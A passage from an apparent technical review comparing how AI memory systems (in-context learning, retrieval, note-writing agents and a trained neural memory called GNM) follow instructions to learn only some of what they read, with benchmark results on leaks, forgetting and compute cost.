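A clinic can also leave the model's weights alone and store text, either the documents themselves or notes that a model writes about them. If the store holds whole documents, the model has to apply the learning instruction at the read step, every time someone asks something. If it holds notes, a model applies the instruction once, at the write step, by leaving the excluded content out. Bennett and colleagues compared their own system with both designs:

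| System | What it stores | What the model sees with each question |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | Every document with its instruction | All the pairs |
| RAG | Every document with its instruction | Up to four pairs that match the question |
| MemoryAgent-ICL | One note per document | All the notes, or the latest ones that fit |
| MemoryAgent-RAG | One note per document | The notes that match the question |

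### Ignoring text that is still in the prompt

Suppose the ICL system has stored the three-fact document with the instruction to learn only the facts about continents. When a user asks what position Jesper Olsen plays, the prompt contains "quarterback" next to his name, and the right answer, "midfielder", is only in the model's weights. The model has to find the line, match it to the instruction that came with that document, and answer as though the line weren't there. For a question about Angola, it has to use the document's answer instead of the one in its weights.

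Bennett and colleagues put worked examples of this behaviour in the prompt, including one in which the assistant answers "midfielder" despite the document. They tried five versions of the prompt, and selectivity stayed between 18.6% and 22.0%.

Retrieval shortens the prompt but doesn't solve this problem. A search based on a question about Olsen's position will probably return the document that calls him a quarterback. Retrieval therefore tends to leave out excluded content only when that content is irrelevant to the question and would do no harm.

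Researchers have known since at least 2023 that language models have difficulty ignoring text in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many variants of 100 school mathematics problems, each with one added sentence that didn't affect the answer. A problem about fairground tickets, for example, might also mention how far a neighbour rides to the bus. Of the problems that models of the time had solved in their original form, at most 18% were still solved in every variant. This is a strict measure, because a problem counts as failed if the model gets even one variant wrong. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information consistently helped, as did including a worked example that contained irrelevant information.

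Results with newer models are mixed. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that an irrelevant sentence in front of a factual question lowered the logit of the correct answer, whether the sentence was about physics, another country or a different fact about the same country. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model read the passage containing the answer alongside documents that matched the question but didn't answer it. Its accuracy was 44.7% with one such document and 37.8% with four. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant information barely affected most models when they judged whether a request or reply was safe.

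Training can make models more resistant to distraction. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with strong distractors, and the models improved even on problems unlike those in training. Fine-tuning also raised the selectivity of Bennett and colleagues' ICL system to 51.5%, though the system still used about half of what it should have ignored.

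### When the excluded text answers the question

Excluded content is harder to ignore than a stray sentence because it often looks like the answer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) studied a case much closer to the clinic's old and current doses. They gave models a long list that repeatedly updated the value of each of 46 items, such as "visual art" or "landform", then asked for the latest value of each.

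Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. At 400 updates per item, the largest models still did fairly well, but all but one medium-sized model scored 0%. Notes in the list telling the model to forget the earlier values or focus on the recent ones helped only marginally.

A clinic's case would usually be milder, since a dose may change three times rather than 400, and a patient asks about one drug at a time. When Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and varied how many items they asked about, Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time for two items but less than 5% of the time for all 46. Still, the errors that do occur are hard to notice. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which tested 39 models, more than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. In all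 39, old entries disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse.

Consumer assistants have a similar problem with their memories of users. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), these assistants usually place a fixed list of text memories in the system prompt at the start of every conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each with a list of memories, some from unrelated parts of the user's life. Another model scored how much the unrelated memories intruded on each answer. The median failure rate was 53%.

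That rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also included 100 questions that required the memories, so a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring every memory. GPT-5.2 had the fewest intrusions, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories.

In CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, models complete tasks with a memory of 100 or more facts about an invented person. Labels specify which facts would be inappropriate for each task, such as medical history in a loan application, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026). *Mitigating Over-Personalization* reports that frontier models disclosed inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%. Explicit learning instructions might lower these rates, because they state what is relevant and the models in CIMemories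 had to judge it themselves.

Counting disclosures can also miss some of the effect of stored memories. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that memories in a prompt can influence a model's output in ways that reveal their presence, even if the model never repeats them.

### Writing only what the instruction permits

MemoryAgent filters each document before storing it, so the model doesn't have to ignore anything at the read step. When a document arrives, Llama 3 8B reads it with its learning instruction and writes a note in two stages. First it numbers every fact in the document and marks each one KEEP, DROP or REFUSE-LIST, with a reason of a few words. Then it writes the note, copying every KEEP fact word for word. The software stores the note and discards the checklist, the document and the instruction.

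For the three-fact document, the checklist depends on the instruction as follows:

| Line in the document | Learn only the facts about continents | Learn everything, but refuse questions about the sports facts |
|---|---|---|
| Angola is in Antarctica | KEEP | KEEP |
| Jesper Olsen plays as quarterback | DROP | REFUSE-LIST |
| Honda makes the Nintendo e-Reader | DROP | KEEP |

Under the first instruction, the note contains only "Angola is in Antarctica". The system prompt tells the model to trust its notes over its own beliefs, and to use its own knowledge for questions the notes don't cover. When asked about Olsen, the model finds nothing in the note and can still answer "midfielder", as before.

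Writing the note is easier than ignoring the document. The model has to sort statements into categories and copy some of them, but it doesn't have to work out what it would have output without the document. With the same Llama 3 8B model, MemoryAgent-ICL reached 84.7% selectivity, compared with 22.0% for ordinary ICL.

With the first version of the prompt, the writer also left out facts that it should have kept. The notes contained only 69% of the facts that the test asked about. Adding the checklist, which requires the writer to decide on every line before starting the note, raised this to 92%. About one fact in twelve is still missing, and the answering model can't recover it because the document is no longer available.

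The test documents were short bulleted lists with one fact per line, which suits a checklist. In a clinic's transcript, a nurse may mention an outdated dose and call for the surgeon in the same sentence. Copying that sentence word for word would put the dose in the note, and dropping it would lose the call for the surgeon. The writer would have to rephrase it, which carries the same risks as rewriting a document for training.

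### Why a refusal has to name its subject

Under the second instruction in the table, the note has to contain a refusal rule as well as the permitted facts. It lists the lines about Angola and the e-Reader, then ends with a rule such as "If the user asks what position Jesper Olsen plays, reply 'Sorry'". The note includes Olsen's name but not the word "quarterback".

The note must name Olsen because the answering model is never given the document. From a rule to refuse "the sports facts from the document", the model could not work out which facts to withhold. A rule to refuse all questions about sport would be too broad, since the instruction covers only the facts in this document and the model should still answer questions about other footballers. In the ordinary ICL system, the rule can stay general because the model can look up the sports facts in the document. With retrieval, the name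 also helps the search find the note when someone asks about Olsen.

A refusal rule therefore reveals that the document contained something about its subject. This hardly matters for a footballer, but a note with a rule to refuse questions about a named patient's test results reveals that the patient had tests. If the clinic wants no trace of a topic, it should tell the system to ignore that topic, because a DROP line adds nothing to the note.

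### How notes change over long use

MemoryAgent follows a fixed prompt and never edits its notes. Other systems let a model reorganise its store. Bennett and colleagues mention *Mem-α* (2025) and *Memory-R1* (2026), which use reinforcement learning to train models to manage external memory. A reward that counted only correct answers would favour storing excluded content along with the rest, as it would with SEAL, the model that learned to write its own training text.

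Repeated editing can make stored text less useful even when everything in the store is permitted. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn records of past tasks into general lessons and keep revising those lessons. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

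The choice of puzzles may partly explain the size of that drop, since a set that a model solved perfectly once will include some lucky successes. A larger test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, gives a better estimate: average accuracy was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

The pattern also appeared outside puzzles. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, no better than without notes. Zhang and colleagues also gave four more capable models full control over their notes, including the ability to delete them, and each model improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 had fallen from a peak of 80% to 68%, below the 78% it scored without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48% but stayed above its starting point of 40%.

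To find which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do or see at each update, and measured its accuracy after 400 steps:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited one | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
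| Wrote no notes and kept the full records | 76.6% |

MemoryAgent works like the method in the fourth row, because it writes each note from the new document alone and never returns to it. It also copies facts instead of generalising from them, so it should avoid most of this decline. But copying suits only some of what the clinic wants to learn. To learn when nurses escalate, a system has to find and summarise a pattern across many calls, and this kind of summarising went wrong in these experiments.

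Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the full records and summarising only occasionally. This conflicts with a learning instruction, because a full transcript still contains the old doses. A clinic could store the transcripts where the answering model can't access them, and have another model periodically write new notes from all of them. The excluded content would remain in the archive but would not appear in any prompt used to answer a patient.

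### What people can do with notes, and what notes cost

Like other text stores, notes have the advantage that people can read, correct and delete them. In WebShop, one faulty lesson led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product, and its success rate rose when Zhang and colleagues removed that lesson. Deletion is less reliable once a system has merged several records into one lesson, because the same content may remain in other entries in different words.

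People also have to know that stored text exists before they can check it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. The entries included health information for 35% of the users. A clinic that relied on staff to catch mistakes would need to schedule regular reviews of the notes.

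Storing whole documents lets the clinic change its mind later. If it decides that the agent should learn the sports facts, an operator can edit the stored instruction, and the Olsen line is still there. With MemoryAgent, the writer has already discarded that line, so the clinic would need another copy of the document. A mistake at the write step also affects every later answer, whereas a model that reads the whole document may get the same fact wrong on one question and right on the next.

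Notes also take time to write. Storing a document for ICL or RAG requires almost no computation, but MemoryAgent generates a checklist and a note token by token, which takes about six times as much computation as an update to Bennett and colleagues' neural memory. The collection of notes also grows with every document. MemoryAgent-ICL has a fixed token budget for notes and leaves out the oldest ones when they no longer fit, so a permitted fact can be missing from the prompt even though its note is still in the store. MemoryAgent-RAG can still retrieve old notes, but only if the search connects them with the user's question.

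## A neural memory that reads the learning instruction

Bennett and colleagues propose generalized neural memory (GNM), which also applies the learning instruction once, when a document arrives, but stores vectors instead of a written note. A language model computes these vectors in a single pass over the instruction and the document. GNM has no checklist that marks each fact KEEP or DROP, and nobody can read the vectors as text, so training must ensure that they reflect the instruction.

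### The memory underneath

GNM starts from MEMORYLLM, the Llama 2 model with a pool of memory vectors at every layer. *M+* describes a later version built on Llama 3.1 8B, with 12,800 vectors per layer. Bennett and colleagues also use a Llama 3 version.

Each write replaces 256 randomly chosen vectors in each layer of the memory pool with new ones. A question's hidden states then attend to the pool much as they would to earlier words in a prompt.

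Wang and colleagues tested several parts of this design. When they blended old and new vectors instead of overwriting the old ones, the model couldn't fully recover even the text it had just stored. Memory in only one layer was almost useless. Writing 128 vectors instead of 256 would slow the loss of old content, but it lowered accuracy on SQuAD questions about a newly stored passage from 39% to 25%.

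MEMORYLLM stores facts well but not selectively. After Wang and colleagues wrote a false CounterFACT statement into the pool, the model gave the false answer 98.5% of the time, but its accuracy on facts the update should not have changed fell from 82.1% to 57.0%. This is the Kenya problem from the opening example, and GNM's training includes questions about neighbouring facts to correct it.

### Memories that store what is surprising

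Some neural memories use gradients to decide what to store. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a small neural network as the memory and keep training it while the larger model is in use. The model computes two vectors from each incoming token, a key k and a value v, and the memory network should output v when it receives k. The squared error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this error surprise, because it is large when the memory can't yet produce the value. If M_t stands for the network's weights after token t, the update is

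M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − γ_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

Here α_t controls how much the memory forgets, and γ_t controls how strongly it responds to the current token x_t. The factor η_t carries earlier surprise forward, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising token. All three factors depend on the text.

This rule doesn't take a learning instruction. It would probably store an unfamiliar dose more strongly than the routine phrases around it, as ordinary fine-tuning does. *ATLAS* (2025) measures surprise over a window of text, but doesn't give the user any control either. In one version of Titans, attention processes a segment before the memory stores it, so an instruction in the same segment could affect what gets stored. But training on ordinary text doesn't teach the system to follow that instruction.

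Bennett and colleagues chose MEMORYLLM because its code is open and it separates the write step from the read step. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that Titans came without code and left several design choices unclear.

### Adding the instruction to the write step

GNM changes the text that the model processes when it writes to memory. The input begins with the learning instruction and continues with the document, each between its own pair of markers. The order matters because a language model computes each hidden state from the current token and those before it. When the model reaches "quarterback", it can attend to "learn only the facts about continents", so its hidden state at that word can differ from the one under "learn only the facts about sports". If the instruction came last, the hidden states within the document would be the same under both instructions.

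In GNM, the model outputs the memory vectors, so the instruction can shape them just as it shapes a reply in conversation. Unlike fine-tuning, GNM doesn't run an optimiser when a document arrives.

The prompt at the read step contains only the user's question. In the fact tests, this question was a request to complete a phrase with one word.

The new input format achieves little without training. When Bennett and colleagues gave the original MEMORYLLM the instruction and the document in this format, its selectivity was 19.2%, compared with 77.4% for GNM.

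The memory may still contain some of the instruction even after the instruction is removed from the prompt. The test documents were lists of at most eight short facts, and the instructions were also short, so the two together probably often came to fewer than 256 tokens. In that case, the 256 stored vectors would include the hidden states at the instruction's words. GNM could then store an excluded fact along with a trace of the instruction, and combine them when a question arrives. The training described below would reward this as much as leaving the fact out, if the answers were the same. A later section examines which of these GNM does.

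A clinic's transcripts would be much longer than these lists. *M+* cuts long texts into 512-token chunks and writes each one to memory separately, so the software would have to repeat the instruction before every chunk, as with Doc-to-LoRA.

### How Bennett and colleagues train it

GNM learns from short sequences of documents, called episodes. For the version that handles facts, the procedure is:

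1. Draw four documents, each a list of three to eight false facts from different categories, and assign each one an output format, such as a JSON layout.
2. Choose an instruction for each document. One of the four gets an instruction to copy only its format in later answers. Each of the others gets an instruction either to learn the facts in one category or to learn everything but refuse questions about one category.
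3. Write the first document and its instruction into memory.
4. Draw probes. If the instruction was to learn one category, ask about a permitted fact, an excluded fact and a neighbouring fact. If it was to refuse one category, ask about two refused facts, a permitted fact and a neighbour of each kind. Add probes about earlier documents in the episode.
5. Have the model answer from memory, and compute the cross-entropy against the right answers.
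6. Send the gradient back through the read step and the write step for this document.
7. Keep the memory and repeat from step 3 with the next document. After every six episodes, or 24 documents, change the weights.

The right answers for permitted, excluded and neighbouring facts are the same as in the opening example, and the right answer for a refused fact is "sorry". Once an episode has included a format instruction, every right answer must also use that format. Training stops when the loss on a separate set of documents no longer falls.

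The loss counts only these answers, not the words of the document. If the model answers "quarterback" when the instruction excludes that answer, the loss pushes the model towards "midfielder".

The sixth step is essential. Write L for the loss on the current probes, θ for the model's weights and M_t for the memory after the current document. The weights affect L both directly, when the model reads the memory, and through the vectors that it wrote:

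dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂M_t)(∂M_t/∂θ)

The first term treats the memory as fixed and improves how the model uses it. The second term measures how slightly different vectors from the write step would have changed the answers. After a leak about Olsen, the second term changes the write step so that the stored vectors make "quarterback" less likely. GNM lost most of its advantage when Bennett and colleagues trained it without this term, as a later section describes.

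The gradient goes back only as far as the current write. Suppose the model has stored three documents and answers a probe about the first one incorrectly. Training on that error can improve how the model reads the memory, or how it writes the third document without disturbing what is already there. It can't teach the model to store the first document better, because training treats the earlier memory as fixed.

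A second version of GNM learns users' preferences from short conversations and answers multiple-choice questions. After each conversation in training, the model gets one probe about a permitted preference, one about an excluded preference, one about an earlier conversation and one about the next conversation, which it hasn't seen yet. The right answer to the last probe is the one the model gives with an empty memory.

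Doc-to-LoRA's training lacked irrelevant questions of this kind. Permitted preferences still have the most weight in GNM's loss, three times that of either excluded preferences or probes about the next conversation. Bennett and colleagues trained this version on six A100 processors, with 2,560 conversations in each pass through the data.

### Why the instructions are random

If the training data always excluded facts about sports, GNM could learn to leave out sports facts without using the instruction. It would do well on similar documents but fail if a user asked it to learn only the sports facts. Bennett and colleagues prevent this by choosing the target category at random from those in the document.

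For example, suppose a document has five facts, the instruction is to learn one of the five categories, and training then tests the permitted fact and one of the four excluded facts. The Olsen line is the permitted fact in one-fifth of cases and the tested excluded fact in another fifth (4/5 × 1/4). So when a probe is about Olsen, "quarterback" and "midfielder" are equally likely to be right.

A system that doesn't use the instruction can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss on these probes is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, however well it has learned the document. A system that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero. A system can't pick out the facts to learn by whether they are true, because every fact in the document is false and only the instruction specifies which ones to learn.

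Bennett and colleagues also sorted the training facts into documents five times, in different combinations, so the same fact could be permitted in one document and excluded in another. This makes it harder for the model to memorise a single right answer for each fact in its weights. They used nine paraphrases of the training instructions as well.

In the clinic, each type of document would usually come with the same instruction, so nearly every transcript might come with a request to exclude doses. A model trained only on those pairs could learn to exclude doses regardless of the instruction, and would then fail if the doctors changed it. To avoid this, the clinic would have to train the model on transcripts with other instructions too, including ones that nobody there expects to use. The clinic would also need questions and correct answers for both the permitted and the excluded content.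 Bennett and colleagues built their own data because they knew of no existing benchmark that met these requirements, and they hope future work will gather large datasets for this task.

### What changes during training and during use

All of this training takes place before users supply any documents. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and each new document changes only the memory.

| | GNM's training | A user's document arrives | A user asks a question |
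|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Change | Fixed | Fixed |
| Memory vectors | Change | Change | Fixed |
| Learning instruction | In the input | In the input | Absent |
| Right answers to probes | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

A user can therefore give a new instruction with every document without training anything, which inoculation prompting and gradient routing don't allow. But GNM can follow a new instruction only if what it learned from the training instructions generalizes to it. Bennett and colleagues test this on users' preferences, with topics they never used in training.

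Fixed weights also protect the model's earlier knowledge from repeated updates, but old documents can still disappear from the memory because the pool has a fixed size.

### Long streams of documents

If a pool holds N vectors per layer and each write replaces K of them, a stored vector survives t later writes with probability

(1 − K/N)^t

With the 12,800 vectors of the Llama 3.1 version, each write replaces 2% of the pool. A document's original 256 vectors per layer then disappear as follows:

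| Later documents | Expected number of vectors left per layer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 209 |
| 50 | 93 |
| 100 | 34 |
| 400 | 0.08 |

After 400 documents, any given layer has almost certainly lost the first one. For streams this long, Bennett and colleagues add a long-term store based on *M+*.

In *M+*, the vectors that a write pushes out of the pool go into a second store, which holds up to 150,000 per layer. When a question arrives, a retriever selects 2,560 of them for each layer, and the model uses these together with 10,240 vectors from the ordinary pool. The retriever consists of two small networks, one for the question and one for the stored vectors, trained to give related pairs a high score. In a test with about 81,000 stored vectors, the retriever found about 30% of the relevant ones, compared with 3% for random selection. *M+* could recall facts after more than 160,000 tokens of other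 text, while MEMORYLLM's recall had been poor beyond 20,000.

GNM uses a simpler retriever that needs no training. It keeps the vectors from each document together. For each question, it uses the model's middle layers to compute the cosine similarity between the question's hidden states and every document's vectors. It then places the vectors of the highest-scoring documents in front of the question at each layer. Bennett and colleagues trained GNM on episodes of only four documents, so the long tests also show how well the memory works in a setting it wasn't trained for.

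Grouping the vectors by document could also let an operator remove one transcript by deleting its group, which isn't possible in a pool that mixes and overwrites vectors at random. Traces of the transcript might remain in the next document's vectors, though, because MEMORYLLM processes each new text together with the most recent memory vectors.

The long-term store also takes up a lot of space. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, 256 vectors per layer come to about 34 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 67 megabytes per document, or about 27 gigabytes for 400 documents. By comparison, a short list of facts stored as text would take up about a kilobyte.

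### What it costs to write and read

A GNM write takes one forward pass over the instruction and the document, which uses about one-sixth as much computation as generating a MemoryAgent note. The difference should depend on the length of the note, since longer notes take more steps to generate. ICL and RAG skip this step, but the model must process a document's text again whenever it appears in the prompt for a question.

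Bennett and colleagues compared how much computation each system needed to read from memory. They counted arithmetic operations per generated token, including each token's share of prompt processing, and averaged ten runs at each memory size from 1 to 50 documents. GNM needed the fewest operations, and its count stayed constant as the number of documents grew.

GNM needs the same amount of computation per question however many documents it has read, because the model attends to a fixed number of memory vectors per layer. Wang and colleagues note that attention computation grows in proportion to that number, so a larger memory increases the computation for every question.

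These measurements don't establish that reading from the long-term store also takes a constant amount of computation. Fifty documents produce 12,800 vectors per layer, as many as the whole pool in the Llama 3.1 version, so the measured range ends roughly where a long-term store would start to matter. Beyond that point, the number of vectors the model attends to can stay fixed, but the retriever has to score every stored document, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of documents.

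For a few hundred documents, the extra computation may be small. Comparing one vector with a document's 256 vectors takes about 2 million operations per layer, so a retriever that uses ten layers needs about 8 billion operations to score 400 documents. That is half of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process a single token. The extra computation would be minor if the retriever made one vector for the whole question, but comparing every token separately would increase the computation needed to process the question by about half. With 40,000 documents, even the single-vector method would take more computation than processing a 30-token question. Storing one average vector per document or building a search index could reduce this, though either might make retrieval less accurate.

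Counts of arithmetic operations also leave out the time spent moving vectors between processors. *M+* keeps its long-term store in ordinary memory to save space on the graphics processor. In its timing tests, *M+* was slower than MEMORYLLM without the store, mainly because of retrieval. Bennett and colleagues' claim that GNM uses constant resources to read is therefore well supported for the fixed pool, but not for the system they use on streams of hundreds of documents.

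The training it needs also makes GNM harder to move to a new language model. The first stage of preparing Llama 3.1 8B for *M+* took four weeks on eight A100 processors, and GNM skips this stage only because it starts from a model that already has a memory. A clinic that wanted to use GNM with another model would have to add and train a memory, and then train it to follow instructions. With MemoryAgent, the clinic could try the same prompt on the new model immediately.

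## Tests on user preferences and on vague instructions

Bennett and colleagues' first benchmark consists of lists of false statements, which few people would give to an assistant. They built their second from conversations in which users talk about themselves. Someone who mentions a diet, a hobby and a family quarrel in one conversation may want the assistant to remember only the diet.

### Conversations with one permitted topic

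Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, created 1,000 fictional users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. The users reveal their preferences indirectly in conversations, for instance in the text of an email they want help with. Each preference comes with a question that the user might ask later and four reasonable replies, only one of which suits the preference. Frontier models chose that reply only 37–48% of the time.

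Bennett and colleagues removed that difficulty by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite each preference as a plain sentence, such as "I prefer Sony cameras and Sony-compatible accessories." Their benchmark therefore tests whether a system follows an instruction about clearly stated preferences, and its scores are not comparable with those from the original dataset.

Each test conversation contains two to five of one user's preferences, each on a different topic. The learning instruction names one topic, as in "Pay attention only to preferences about music tastes", and then briefly lists what the topic covers. The preference on that topic is the permitted content, and the others are excluded.

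Ten topics never appear in the training conversations: sports, music, travel, fashion, technology, photography, gardening, education, science and pets. Every test instruction targets one of them. The test instructions use the same six sentence patterns as the training instructions, so the benchmark tests new topics only in familiar sentence patterns. The held-out topics also appear in the test conversations only as targets, so a system that stored unfamiliar topics better than familiar ones could score well without using the instruction. Nothing in GNM's training favored this, and its scores fall when the same conversations come with vaguer instructions, so it evidently uses the instructions. Pairing each test conversation with two different instructions would have shown more directly that it does.

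The topic labels come from the source dataset and don't always fit. In one sample conversation, the instruction is to remember wellness habits such as yoga and meditation, but the preference labeled as permitted is the user's memory of feeling isolated while recovering from a soccer injury. A person could reasonably leave that out, so some errors in the results may be defensible readings of the instruction.

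### The privacy case is missing

Jiang and colleagues deliberately included conversations in which users disclose phone numbers, home addresses or software passwords, and others in which users ask the chatbot not to remember something. Bennett and colleagues removed the requests to forget because they were studying fixed preferences rather than revisions, and removed the sensitive data because it didn't fit a conversation in which users introduce themselves.

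The benchmark therefore doesn't test privacy, although private information is one of the paper's examples of what an instruction might exclude. A low leak rate for hobbies doesn't establish that the system would handle a passport number safely. Passport numbers also differ from hobbies in that a model can't guess them and a single leak may do lasting harm.

Users may ask a system to forget content long after it has stored it. GNM's learning instruction comes with a document and controls only the memory write for that document. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests the later stage with simulated conversations in which memories change or users delete them. Its score penalises answers that rely on invalid memories and revealed large gaps in both language models and memory agents that standard measures had missed.

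### Measuring leaks

The model answers each question by choosing a letter from A to D. For a question about an excluded preference, let b be the option it picks with an empty memory, a the option it picks after the update, and z the option that suits the excluded preference. The benchmark then has three measures:

Leak = P(a = z)

Preserved = P(a = b)

P(Leak | Deviation) = P(a = z | a ≠ b)

Preserved uses the strict standard, which is the model's own earlier answer. Leak counts only the answers that match the excluded preference. The third measure is the share of changed answers that changed to the excluded preference.

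This last measure separates the influence of the excluded preference from the disturbance that any update may cause to unrelated answers. If a change has nothing to do with the excluded preference, the new answer should be the preferred one of the three remaining options about 33.3% of the time. A much higher share suggests that the excluded content is influencing the answers.

The chance level assumes that the model is equally likely to pick each of the three remaining options, which may not be true. A stricter comparison would remove the excluded preference from the conversation, update the model on the rest, and count how often its changed answers still matched that preference.

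These measures also need b and z to be different. Suppose a user says that she hosts Scandinavian-style Christmas dinners, the instruction excludes this, and the model would have suggested such a dinner anyway. Even if the model ignored the conversation perfectly, it would still pick the preferred option, and the test would wrongly count this as a leak. Bennett and colleagues therefore dropped every question for which GNM or fine-tuned ICL already picked the preferred option without memory. This removed 39.4% of the evaluations and left 892 for the main results.

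Without the filter, Leak is 24.8% for GNM and 34.4% for fine-tuned ICL. These figures are less alarming than they look, because a model that guessed at random among four options would pick the preferred one 25% of the time without having seen the conversation. GNM has the lower Leak and the higher overall score without the filter, with it, and with two other versions of it, so the choice of filter doesn't explain GNM's lead.

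With the filter in place, the three measures for these two systems are related by

Leak = (1 − Preserved) × P(Leak | Deviation)

A system can therefore reduce leaks by changing fewer answers or by making changes that have less to do with the excluded preference.

### GNM and fine-tuned ICL

In the main test, the system stored conversations in sequences of ten and answered questions about each conversation just after storing it. Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on permitted preferences and (100 − Leak).

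| System | Accuracy | Preserved | Leak | P(Leak \| Deviation) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 49.8% | 51.6% | 29.2% | 53.5% | 58.5 |
| RAG | 34.9% | 52.2% | 23.3% | 43.9% | 48.0 |
| MEMORYLLM | 21.7% | 67.0% | 20.9% | 47.9% | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuned ICL | 91.5% | 82.3% | 10.5% | 59.5% | 90.5 |
| GNM | 93.6% | 81.4% | 6.1% | 32.8% | 93.8 |

The original MEMORYLLM picked the preferred option about as often for excluded preferences as for permitted ones, so the instruction had little effect on it. Training made a large difference to both GNM and ICL. Fine-tuned ICL used only about one in ten of the preferences it should have ignored, compared with about half of the facts it should have ignored in the fact tests.

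GNM and fine-tuned ICL changed almost the same share of their answers about excluded preferences, 18.6% and 17.7%. About a third of GNM's changed answers matched the excluded preference, the share expected by chance, compared with about three-fifths of fine-tuned ICL's. GNM's advantage therefore comes from what its answers change to, not from changing fewer of them.

Bennett and colleagues trained each system six times with different random seeds to check that this wasn't due to chance in one training run. GNM's average Leak was 5.2%, against 8.5% for fine-tuned ICL, and GNM's worst run leaked less than fine-tuned ICL's best. GNM's lead in accuracy was smaller, 93.6% against 92.0%, and it was ahead in five of the six pairs.

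Fine-tuned ICL preserved 85.5% of original answers on average, compared with 80.9% for GNM, and it was ahead in every pair. The main results understate this difference because they come from the pair with the smallest gap. Fine-tuned ICL therefore did better by the strict standard. The Score doesn't reflect this because it includes Leak but not Preserved.

Bennett and colleagues regard GNM's extra changes as harmless drift, which is fair if the only concern is that excluded content might influence an answer. A clinic would also care about the drift itself, because an unrelated conversation could still change the advice a patient gets. Across the six runs, GNM's changed answers matched the excluded preference 27.2% of the time, which is below the assumed chance level. The preferred option may be less attractive than the other two, or GNM may have learned to avoid it slightly, which would be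 closer to disbelieving the content than to ignoring it.

The main results don't include MemoryAgent, which writes notes and was more selective than GNM in the fact tests. A note-writer should do well on these conversations because their sentences are plain. The comparison with fine-tuned ICL therefore doesn't show whether a neural memory is better for preferences than a filtered note.

### After hundreds of conversations

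GNM's performance declines over longer streams, but it still had the highest Score of all the systems at each of the eight intervals reported. When Bennett and colleagues stored 400 conversations in a row and asked about one stored 300 conversations earlier, GNM's Score was 73.2. That would correspond to an accuracy of about 60% if Leak had stayed at 6.1%.

A system that forgets a permitted preference gets that question wrong, which hurts one half of the Score. Forgetting an excluded preference helps the other half, because the system then appears to be selective. Low Leak after hundreds of conversations is therefore weak evidence that an instruction still works. The comparison with fine-tuned ICL also means something different after about 40 conversations, which is all that system's prompt can hold. Past that limit, it can't answer from the conversation, whatever the instruction was.

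### Instructions that only give a reason

People are more likely to tell an assistant why they are sharing something than to tell it to pay attention only to their travel preferences, which they rarely do. Bennett and colleagues wrote three sentences giving such a reason for each held-out topic, including "I'd like your future vacation suggestions to suit me better". None uses a word such as "remember" or "ignore", names the topic or excludes anything. The researchers replaced the explicit instructions with these sentences and tested both systems without further training.

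GNM's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.3%, and its Leak about doubled, from 6.1% to 12.5%. Fine-tuned ICL's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 79.6%, and its Leak nearly tripled, from 10.5% to 29.4%. When fine-tuned ICL changed an answer about an excluded preference, the new answer matched that preference 85.8% of the time. The rate for GNM was 48.8%, which was also no longer close to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two systems could be due to chance, unlike the difference in Leak.

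Some of these leaks are arguably not errors. A user who wants better vacation suggestions hasn't asked the assistant to forget that she is vegan, and she might be annoyed if it did. The benchmark treats a stated purpose as a request to exclude everything else. Both systems had learned from instructions of that kind, so the result shows that GNM generalized this exclusion to new wording better than fine-tuned ICL did, but not that it was better at inferring what users would want.

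A clinic might tell the system, "We're sharing these calls so that you know when to get a doctor." This gives the purpose of the transcripts but doesn't mention dosing. If the staff need the system to leave out old doses, they should include that in the instruction.

### Instructions written by another model

A second model can turn a vague remark into an explicit instruction before GNM stores the conversation. In another experiment, each conversation ended with the user explaining why they were sharing the information. Without seeing the test questions, Llama 3 8B read the transcript and wrote a one-sentence learning instruction. GNM and fine-tuned ICL then used that instruction, again without further training.

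Bennett and colleagues tested one conversation at a time here, so the figures differ slightly from those for sequences of ten.

| Instruction | GNM accuracy | GNM Leak | Fine-tuned ICL accuracy | Fine-tuned ICL Leak |
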